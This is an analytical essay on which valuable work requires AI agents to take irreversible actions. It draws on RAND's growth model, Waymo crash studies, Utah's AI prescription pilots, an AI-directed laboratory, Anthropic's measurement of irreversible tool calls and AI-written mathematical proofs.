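The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) takes a different view in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, where tools and agents specialise instead of competing. He compares intelligence to physical strength. He is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram load, but he could lift more than she can by driving a forklift, which would supply the strength while he supplied the goal.

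A language model can supply intelligence in the same way. Developers spend the vast majority of its training compute on teaching it to predict how a text continues, which doesn't require it to act or pursue goals. A person can then use the model, or developers can turn it into an agent with extra training or instructions. On this view, most of the agent's intelligence comes from a component that learned without acting. That weakens Gwern's claim that tool AIs must be less intelligent, but it doesn't make a forklift as valuable without a driver, and Barak says plainly that the driver can be an AI.

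The division of labour may have become less clear since 2023. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company trains the models for its software engineering agent Codex together with their harness (the instructions and tools through which they act). The models therefore practise using tools during training. This fits Gwern's expectation that acting improves performance, but it doesn't show that the practice has to include irreversible actions, because a developer can let a model practise on copies of software and discard them afterwards.

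Karnofsky had become less confident in his forecast by 2016, when he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he attributed this to progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour. He thought this progress might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool AI. He had also expected that people would be able to see how a system reached its conclusions, but reinforcement learning made this harder. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

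The record so far is mixed. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), an online discussion held a few months after the release of ChatGPT, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Developers have kept doing so, and agents such as Codex are now ordinary products. Karnofsky was right for a time that AI would only advise by default, and he is still right that developers can separate advising from acting, since the same model can do either depending on which tools a company connects to it. Gwern was right that people would want the agents. But most of what those agents do is reversible, if Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible tool calls is anywhere near correct.

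### What RAND's growth model measures

Tobias Sytsma, in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what an economy would lose by using AI only as an assistant. Sytsma compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces a worker. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and their number grows with the supply of computing hardware. The difference is visible in the formulas for total output, Y:

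Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and H is the number of human workers. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets to 0.35, is the share of output that goes to the owners of K. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace, from 1 to 10. In Agent World, agents also raise A by doing research by themselves. In Tool World, AI raises A only by making human researchers 10% to 90% more productive.

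Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, with different values for the uncertain quantities. The economy grew by an average of 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The average gap was 3.8 percentage points, and the median was 2.6. By 2045, the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large.

That last figure is an average, and a few runs with explosive growth pull it up. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%. After 20 years at this rate, an economy is about 1.65 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, by around 0.1 percentage points a year, when agents were inefficient and computing hardware was scarce.

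Sytsma calls the overall result unsurprising because it follows from how the two worlds are set up. Output in Tool World can't grow much faster than the number of people and their ideas allow. In Agent World, a company that needs more workers can buy more hardware. The best predictor of the gap is how many agents a given amount of hardware can run, and the top of Sytsma's range for this number is 1,000 times the bottom.

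Karnofsky imagined a tool AI and an agent that were equally intelligent and differed only in the last step. Sytsma's Tool World instead contains narrow systems that never reach general intelligence, so part of the gap comes from having worse AI, not from keeping AI out of the last step.

Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, so no simulation includes a catastrophe. Sytsma calculates that to make up for Tool World's slower growth until 2045, its other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the annual output of 2025, depending on how strongly society dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar, given how much damage a catastrophe could do.

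The formulas don't distinguish between reversible and irreversible actions. An agent that edits drafts all day in an isolated data centre counts towards N just as much as one that moves money. The 3.8 points are therefore an estimate of the value of autonomy under favourable assumptions, not of the value of irreversible actions.

An agent that can act alone but leaves irreversible steps to people fits neither world. Suppose a task used to take an employee an hour, and the agent now does all of it except for one irreversible step that takes the employee a minute. If nothing else limits output, the same staff can finish 60 times as many tasks, far more than the 90% boost that Sytsma allows for an assisted researcher. After that, output again depends on the number of employees, unless the company can shorten the step. Sytsma likewise expects much slower growth in Agent World if AI needs human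 labour alongside it instead of replacing it. Tasks with no irreversible step don't have this limit, so the agent can do them as it would in Agent World. How much the restriction reduces the agent's value therefore depends on how much valuable work contains irreversible steps and how much of a person's time each one takes.

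## Which valuable work cannot be done without irreversible action?

Some jobs include a step that nobody can make reversible without spoiling the job. People value some of these steps, such as signing a contract, because nobody can take them back. Others, such as surgery, are physically irreversible. Some messages, such as prescriptions and emergency warnings, are easy to withdraw until people act on them, which they often do at once.

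An agent can help with such a job without taking the irreversible step itself. The company can let the agent go ahead if a mistake would do little harm, as with the two-dollar postage label. When a mistake would do serious harm, the agent may be able to prepare everything else and leave the step to a person. An agent needs to be able to take a consequential and irreversible step only where handing that step to a person would destroy most of the job's value.

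### Promises, payments, deletions and publications

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can gain by giving up the freedom to change their minds. To adapt one of his examples, suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain by paying $18,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $18,000 would now cost him $23,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and does best to accept $16,000.

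If the buyer could cancel the bet, the seller would ignore it. An undo function would therefore remove the value of the promise along with the risk. Ordinary contracts are similar. If the kitchenware company wants 5,000 pans with its logo on them, the manufacturer needs an order that the company can't cancel once the steel has arrived.

But the agent doesn't have to place the order itself. It can compare manufacturers, negotiate by email on the understanding that nothing binds the company until an employee signs, and write the contract. The employee's signature binds the company as firmly as the agent's acceptance would have. Lacking the power to agree need not weaken the agent as a negotiator. Schelling thought that negotiators often gain strength from being visibly unable to make concessions.

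That observation also points to an exception, because some threats and promises work only if the other side knows that nobody will relent. An employee who can step in might relent, so an agent that applies fixed terms and that nobody can overrule would be more convincing. A person still decides once, by setting the terms and giving up control, but the company is then stuck with any mistake in the terms or in how the agent applies them. This is tolerable where the terms are simple and the possible loss is small, as with a fixed minimum price in an online auction. With a contract worth millions, the company would be deliberately risking a loss it could not recover from.

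Payments are valuable to the recipient partly because they are final. A seller whose customer can reclaim the money for 60 days must either wait before shipping the goods or risk losing both. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, avoids this by making each payment final as soon as the Federal Reserve has credited the receiving bank. Suppose the kitchenware company owes its manufacturer $12,000. The agent can match the invoice to the order, confirm that the pans arrived, notice that the bank details have changed since the last invoice, and fill in the transfer. An employee then needs a minute or two to check the details and release the money, and the payment is as final as if the agent had released it.

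Deletion for privacy has to be permanent too. If a customer asks the company to erase her data and it keeps a restorable copy, it has not done what she asked. Erasing the wrong customer's records could do serious harm, but European data protection law normally gives companies up to a month to deal with such a request, so there is time to check. The agent can hide the records on the first day and list every place where copies exist, and an employee can confirm the name before anything is permanently deleted.

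A publication is useful because other people read it, and nobody can make them forget it. Publishing too early can do a lot of harm. A company that publishes an invention before applying for a European patent usually loses the right to one, even if it withdraws the article the next day. But nearly all of the work comes before publication. Buhl and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a paper. A person could read that paper before it leaves the data centre, and the agent would still have done the research.

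### Physical work that nobody can run backwards

Surgery is consequential and irreversible. A surgeon who removes a healthy kidney by mistake cannot undo it. But much of surgery consists of decisions that an agent can prepare by studying the scans, marking the edges of a tumour and proposing where to cut. A surgeon can then do the cutting, or approve each major stage if a robot does it, because most operations leave time to stop and check.

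In a factory, most irreversible steps do little harm, and the few important ones come early. When a factory makes 5,000 pans, cutting each sheet of steel is irreversible, but a spoiled pan costs only a few dollars to replace, so the mistake is compensable. Releasing the design is more dangerous. If a flaw makes the handle break when the pan is hot, the machines will repeat it in all 5,000 pans and customers will burn themselves. An agent can propose the design and run the machines, while an engineer tests ten pans before approving the other 4,990, so that one approval covers thousands of physical steps.

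### Driverless taxis

A person can drive a car or let software drive it, but cannot approve each of the software's movements in advance, because the car may have to brake for a child within a second. Most of the movements are harmless, but a wrong one can kill somebody, and nobody can identify all the dangerous ones beforehand. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, lets software make these decisions with nobody behind the wheel.

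Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles of this driving in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's crash rates with a human benchmark, which they built from police-reported crashes and state records of how far people drive. Their study was still the latest extension of the crash-rate comparison listed in the literature review of *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a paper from October 2026.

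Crash rates for autonomous vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare because people do not report every minor crash to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues, which covered 7.1 million miles and corrected for this underreporting and for differences in vehicle and road type. They found that autonomous vehicles had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

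Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Human Progress reports that they also had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving both cyclists and motorcyclists.

Insurance claims provide a partial check on these figures because they don't depend on what the police record. Di Lillo and colleagues compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports their results as 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. To account for Waymo's cars being newer than the average person's, they also compared Waymo only with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, and the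 reductions were still 86% and 90%.

Waymo's own later figures also show fewer crashes than human benchmarks. EVwire's *Waymo safety update* reports that the company counted 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over more than 220 million miles. On its website, Waymo has put its rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 0.01 per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21.

Waymo employees wrote the crash-rate studies, so the choice of benchmark deserves scrutiny. But that choice is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because police records and insurance claims agree. A study covering 56.7 million miles can measure injuries well, but it provides much less evidence about deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human driving would be expected to cause fewer than one over that distance.

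Self-driving cars take consequential and irreversible actions with no person approving them, and a single decision can kill. The comparison with human drivers, whose mistakes are also irreversible, justifies this. That comparison is possible because a crash usually harms only a few people and the cars drive enough miles for researchers to count the crashes. An agent that signs one very large contract a year produces too few outcomes to compare this way.

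A taxi company could keep a human driver and use software only to give warnings. The passenger would still arrive, but the software would not be doing the driver's job, and if Waymo's figures are right, more people would be hurt than if the software drove.

### An AI-directed laboratory

Laboratory work also consists of irreversible physical steps, but usually little is lost if one goes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) reports the results of a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs an automated laboratory. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a test tube, using the machinery of cells without the living cells. The recipe has many ingredients, and the project aimed to find mixtures that produce more protein for less money.

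GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, designed experiments and sent them to the laboratory's machines, which mixed the liquids, kept them at the right temperature and measured how strongly the fluorescent test protein glowed. The model then interpreted the measurements and designed the next experiments. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months with minimal human intervention. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gives the scientists some of the credit, however.

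*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a preprint by OpenAI and Ginkgo researchers, reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% from the best earlier result and that the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. According to the preprint, the model and the automated laboratory together carried out the whole cycle from experimental design to new hypotheses.

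Each of those experiments used up chemicals and was physically irreversible, because nobody can separate a failed mixture back into its ingredients. But the laboratory can buy more chemicals at a known price, so the loss is compensable, and no single mixture mattered much. This is close to Christiano's low-stakes setting.

Approving each experiment separately would also have taken a scientist 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, at two minutes per approval and about 200 experiments a day for six months. Most of that time would have gone to preventing the waste of small amounts of liquid. A laboratory worried about some of the ingredients could have approved whole batches instead, which would have taken much less time.

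Gwern's argument that a system learns more by acting is stronger for biochemical experiments than for office software. Developers can copy a database and let an agent practise on the copy, but they have no complete copy of a biochemical reaction. OpenAI similarly contrasts biology with mathematics, where people can often test an idea without a physical experiment. So somebody or something did have to take physically irreversible steps for the model, but those steps did not have to be dangerous.

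Whether an agent's actions in a laboratory can be undone depends on the materials the laboratory chooses to supply, even if the software and machines stay the same. If an experiment wasted the only tissue sample from a patient with a rare disease, it could not be repeated. If the agent could order the ingredients of a toxin, the possible harm would be far more serious than the loss of some chemicals.

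### Warnings and prescriptions

On January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. By then many people had taken shelter or called their families to say goodbye. The correction ended the alarm, but it could not undo what people had already gone through, and it would not have healed anyone injured while running for shelter.

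An agent could write such a warning, choose the area, translate the text, and leave the sending to an official. Since the false alarm, Hawaii has not let even a human employee send an alert without a second person's confirmation. Instructions to a caller whose child is choking are harder to leave to a human, because the delay itself harms the child.

A prescription leaves more time because, after a doctor sends it, a pharmacist can still refuse to fill it and the patient can still decide not to take the medicine. It becomes irreversible when the patient takes the first dose, and how much that matters depends on the drug. Utah is now testing how much of the prescribing an AI system can take over. The state's office for AI policy can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test products under supervision.

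*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), published in Becker's Hospital Review in October, reported that Utah had approved a system from Nolla Health for initial acne prescriptions. A patient answers questions and scans her face with her phone, and the system proposes a treatment within about 10 to 15 minutes. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the system can choose only from treatments approved beforehand, and the pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

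A separate scheme, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The AI system may renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not change the dose. The scheme covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In both schemes, the AI system starts by writing drafts and moves in stages towards acting directly.

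| | New acne prescriptions (Nolla Health) | Renewals (Doctronic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicines** | A short list of creams and gels | 192 drugs for chronic conditions |
| **First stage** | Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. | A physician approves every renewal. |
| **Second stage** | The system prescribes directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. | The system renews directly, and a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards. |
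| **Third stage** | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person. | Physicians review a random sample. |

The acne details come from the company's announcement, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), and match the state's account in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ASCO AI in Oncology gives shorter intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

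Utah made the acne pilot safer mainly by limiting what the system may prescribe. The system may prescribe mild treatments like azelaic acid, whose usual side effects, such as irritated skin, go away when the patient stops using it. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne that can cause serious birth defects. It must also refuse or refer patients who are pregnant, are under 18 or have severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is generally less willing to test a use of AI the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo. It has kept emergency care out of the pilots.

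The state showed the same caution in the renewal scheme. It removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence. It also tightened the condition for leaving the first stage. Originally, 250 renewals of any kind were enough. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250, so a good record with blood pressure pills no longer counts towards antidepressants.

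For Nolla's system to advance, it must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The agreement threshold is not very demanding, since the company already reports more than 96%. The adverse-event condition is stricter but can't rule out rare harm. If 500 patients have no serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, with 95% confidence. Restricting the list of drugs therefore does more to prevent a disaster than the trial record does.

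The monthly samples protect future patients better than current ones. A single wrong prescription has a 10% chance of being in the sample, and a physician may read it weeks after the patient started the treatment. But if the system makes the same mistake in 20 prescriptions, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 88%. Sampling is therefore a sensible way to supervise a system when single mistakes are mild and repeated ones matter, but a poor way to supervise prescriptions of isotretinoin, where a single mistake can cause serious harm.

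Some doctors object even to the renewals. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), saying a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection for the first stage, but not for later stages, when physicians will no longer review every renewal. In July, physicians were still reviewing them all, but the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

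About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its system and the physicians disagreed. But the state also had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It had only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, and patients could get both with a physician still approving every renewal.

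It is therefore unclear how much value depends on letting the system issue the prescription itself. It can question the patient, check for drug interactions and fill in the form, and a physician can approve the result. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, hopes that handing over routine tasks will let doctors look after thousands more patients. That is a reason to save physicians' time, but it doesn't show that the system has to prescribe without a physician's approval.

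### Few of these steps have to be the agent's

Driving is the only one of these jobs that clearly requires the agent itself to take consequential and irreversible steps. Commitments that work because nobody can back out may be another case, though a narrow one. Laboratory work requires the agent to use things up, but only things that can be replaced. Contracts, large payments, permanent deletions, publications and surgery all require an irreversible step, but the agent doesn't have to be the one who takes it. The same is true of prescriptions for now, and of a public warning if an official is on duty.

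Driving differs from the other kinds of work because it combines many steps with the risk of serious harm. A company signs few contracts, so a person can read each one. A laboratory runs hundreds of experiments a day, but a failed one does little harm. A driver makes decisions constantly, and almost any of them could kill someone. Work like this has no small set of dangerous steps to hand to a person, so an agent restricted to reversible actions could not drive.

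## How much of what agents do today is irreversible?

Most agents edit code, look things up or answer messages, and many may never need to take an irreversible action. The best evidence on how often agents take one is a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies use to build software on its models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

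Most of the calls also seemed to be made under some supervision. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, made 80% of the calls, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. But Anthropic's post doesn't give these shares for irreversible calls specifically. From these figures alone, the number of irreversible calls with a person involved could be anywhere from none to all 8,000.

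### How a model classified the calls

The researchers couldn't read customers' calls under privacy rules, so they had Claude, the company's own model, classify them. For each call, Claude received the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point, and it could answer that something was impossible to infer. The researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

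Claude also rated the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm), and the agent's autonomy on a similar scale. The researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Moving containers of metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water, around a laboratory had an average risk of 4.8. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, although nobody can unsend a reminder that people have read. Some of the 8,000 irreversible calls are probably as harmless as these reminders, so the share of calls that are both irreversible and consequential should be below 0.8%.

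### Why the true share could be higher or lower

The main text of Anthropic's post gives one example of an irreversible action, emailing a customer, and leaves the definition to an appendix. The count can change a lot with the definition and the tasks. In the harmless benchmark runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, which averaged about seven calls, their five-class scheme would have stopped an agent about 22 times per 100 calls, and the rule that stops only at high-severity actions would have stopped it about 12 times. Those rules also cover actions that people could repair with some effort, and the benchmark tasks differ from everyday use, so the numbers don't contradict Anthropic's.

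The sample has nearly a million calls, so chance alone would shift the 0.8% by less than 0.02 percentage points. Claude's classification mistakes matter much more, because irreversible calls are so rare. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.8%. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 1.6%.

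Claude also had to judge each call without knowing what happened next, and *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) explains why this can hide damage. The paper separates damage that an agent's tools cannot undo, such as a deletion or a message to an outsider, from damage where the tool could reverse the change but nobody can take back the act. Suppose the kitchenware company's agent marks a purchase as approved. Another call can remove the mark, but by then the supplier may have cut the steel. Someone who looks only at the first call sees an edit to a database field.

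Counting calls also treats very different actions as equal. An agent can send 500 emails one at a time, using 500 calls, or write a short program that sends them all and run it with a single call. The harm is the same, but using the program adds only one irreversible call to the count instead of 500.

The sample may not represent all agents either. It covers one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and it mixes real work with tests. Anthropic suspects that many of the apparent thefts of data were security evaluations, and it couldn't tell whether the financial trades agents ordered took place. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. Programmers can undo most edits to code, so the share of irreversible actions may be higher in other work. For example, if only 0.2% of the software calls were irreversible,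 about 1.4% of all other calls would have to be irreversible to produce the same average.

The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none, while it was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. A person may have written a message in the conversation without steering the agent, for instance when the agent is checking that message for abuse. But a customer's employees may review the agent's work later, in software that Anthropic cannot see.

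Even when a human was really involved, they may not have approved the call. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of calls in the simplest tasks, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. One reason may be that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Another may be that experienced users, who auto-approve actions more often, give agents harder tasks.

### From single calls to whole sessions

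A small share per call can still add up over a long session. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a session of n calls contained at least one irreversible call would be

1 − 0.992ⁿ

The chance of at least one irreversible action is about 5% in a run of seven calls, 55% in a run of 100 and 91% in a run of 300. On these assumptions, an agent that works for long enough will almost certainly take an irreversible action.

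But real calls are not independent. An agent with no tool for sending messages will never send one, while an agent whose job is to send invoices may send 40 in a row. Irreversible calls therefore tend to cluster in certain sessions, leaving more sessions with none. The table shows how much this matters for 100 sessions of 100 calls each, which contain 80 irreversible calls in total at a rate of 0.8%.

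| Where the 80 irreversible calls occur | Sessions with at least one |
|---|---|
| One in each of 80 sessions | 80% |
| Independently, with the same chance for every call | about 55% |
| Only in the 20 sessions whose agents can send messages | about 20% |
| All in one session | 1% |

The third row is closest to how companies set up agents, since they give different agents different tools. The true figure for 100-call sessions is therefore probably well below 55%. It may be lower still because in many of the longest sessions the agent is programming and edits the same files repeatedly. Anthropic notes that such work contributes more than its share of calls to the sample.

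### One irreversible call can be the purpose of a task

Suppose an agent spends 200 calls on a supply contract for the kitchenware company. It reads the manufacturer's terms, compares prices, checks past orders and revises the clauses. It then uses one more call to send the manufacturer a binding acceptance. Only 0.5% of the calls are irreversible, less than Anthropic's average, but the other 200 all prepare for that one.

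With that call forbidden, the company would lose only a few minutes if an employee sent the acceptance instead, but it would lose the whole contract if nobody could send it. The irreversible share of calls is 0.5% in both cases, so it can't measure how much value depends on the irreversible step.

The share of tool calls that are irreversible can be very different from the share of tasks that include an irreversible call. Suppose a company has one agent maintain its website and another answer customers' emails. In a day, the first completes eight programming tasks of 300 calls each, and all of its changes are easy to undo. The second answers 20 emails, using four calls per email to look things up and a fifth to send the reply, which can't be undone. Of the 2,500 calls the two agents make, 20 are irreversible, or 0.8%. But 20 of the 28 tasks, or 71%, include an irreversible call.

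Anthropic's figure is good evidence that most steps are recoverable. Even if the true share of irreversible calls were five times as high, 96% of calls would still be reversible or at least repairable. The figure doesn't show whether most tasks are recoverable from start to finish. Researchers would need to group calls into tasks to find out, and Anthropic says it has no reliable way to do this for its public API. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, but those are overwhelmingly software work.

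Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how well people can oversee agents on the company's own systems, so it doesn't update the figure for customers' agents.

### Companies keep many agents away from irreversible steps

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025, analysed the 86 responses about systems already in use or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

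Only 60 people answered that question, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way from sampling alone. Many respondents came through events and professional networks connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and the researchers warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A ten-step limit also doesn't prevent an agent from sending an email at step three. Recoverability depends on whether the person steps in before the irreversible action, which the survey's step count doesn't measure.

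In the interviews, one team described an agent that investigated faults in the company's computer systems and wrote bug reports but could not change the live systems. At another company, an agent recommended repairs and engineers carried them out. Some teams let agents make changes in a sandbox, where other software checked the work before it reached the live system. Pan and colleagues found that only one of the 20 agents could explore freely instead of following a set workflow, and it also worked in a sandbox. Agents that dealt with outside customers often needed a person's approval at critical steps.

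These arrangements suggest that irreversible calls are rare partly because companies often don't let agents make them. Since the low share reflects current permissions as well as what the work requires, we can't infer from it how much more valuable the same agents would be with fewer limits.

The survey suggests that limited agents can be useful. Among practitioners who had compared their agent with an alternative, such as ordinary software or human workers, 83% preferred the agent. This supports the view that much of the value lies in work people can check or reverse, although a survey of deployed systems tends to miss companies that tried an agent and gave up.

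### Are agents getting more power to act?

Data on agents' tools provides another kind of evidence and covers more than one provider. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used a model to separate tools that only read or analyse information from "action tools", which change something outside the agent. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over that period.

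The 65% figure includes reversible actions, such as editing a file when the agent can restore the old version, so it is not the share of what agents do that is irreversible. It is also calculated as if each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it, although agents use some tools far more often than others. Download records were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and they may mostly reflect what developers try out.

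By the end of the period, half of the downloads were of general-purpose servers, such as those that let an agent control a web browser. Their tool lists reveal even less about reversibility, because the same mouse click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Stein suggests that future studies also classify actions by reversibility.

The tools available to agents indicate where serious actions might occur. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. In higher-stakes occupations, public tools usually handle the less dangerous parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Finance is an exception, with far more public action tools than one would expect given its high stakes. Private tools may handle more dangerous tasks than public ones do.

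The number of public servers with tools for making payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold in the same period. Many more agents can now be given the means to pay, but these counts don't show that payments make up a larger share of what agents do.

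## How much value do drafts and reversible changes deliver?

An agent can save people a lot of work even if it never takes the last step. How much it saves depends on what it leaves for them to do. Suppose a task takes a person h minutes from start to finish. With a draft, the person spends c minutes checking it and, if it is good enough, another a minutes carrying it out. If a share p of the drafts are good enough and the person does the other tasks from scratch, the average saving per task is

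p(h − a) − c

Say an employee of the kitchenware company needs five minutes to answer a customer. Reading a draft takes half a minute, sending it takes almost no time, and 95% of the drafts are usable. The agent then saves an average of 4.25 minutes per email, which is 85% of what the company could save by not involving the employee at all. Driving directions save almost no time, because the user still does all the driving, which takes almost as long as the whole task would without the agent.

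The formula counts only working time. It leaves out the harm done by bad replies that nobody checks and by making customers wait. It also can't measure the value of work that no employee could have done in any amount of time, which includes some of the most impressive drafts of 2026.

### Mathematical proofs

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026, and that OpenAI released its own later that day. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

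The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2. The permanent adds the two products instead, giving 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but nobody had found a fast way to calculate the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none if the computer may only add and multiply.

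A method is fast in this sense if the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the matrix's size n, such as n⁵, which equals 2^(5 log n). Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(k(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some positive constant k. As n grows, (log n)^(4/3) overtakes every fixed multiple of log n, so no fixed power of n is enough.

Both proofs are drafts in the sense used here. If either had been wrong, mathematicians would have rejected it and nothing else would have changed. Both also come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Aaronson considers this check stricter than the review journals normally apply. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the theorem they care about, but that is much less work than checking the whole argument.

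A high failure rate is also tolerable when bad drafts are easy to reject. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,000 others. Those failures used up computing time, whereas an agent that got nine out of ten bank transfers wrong could bankrupt its owner.

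One of the October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding a solution even slightly closer to the best one than the standard methods guarantee is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. This proof has a Lean version too, but people found the proof very hard to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Some of the other manuscripts had no Lean version, so the slow reading was also the only way to check them.

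A thorough check of a proof may not reveal the idea behind it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of an early manuscript. When his advisor asked for the intuition, he couldn't give it. If mathematicians want understanding as well as a correct theorem, they still have a lot to do after the AI finishes. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did some of this work in November for a new algorithm that finds the cheapest way to connect a network. By their account, the AI model produced the main ideas, and they verified, simplified and clarified them.

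People took the only irreversible step in this work, which was publication. OpenAI released its October results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. So AI produced some of the most valuable research of the year without taking any consequential and irreversible action.

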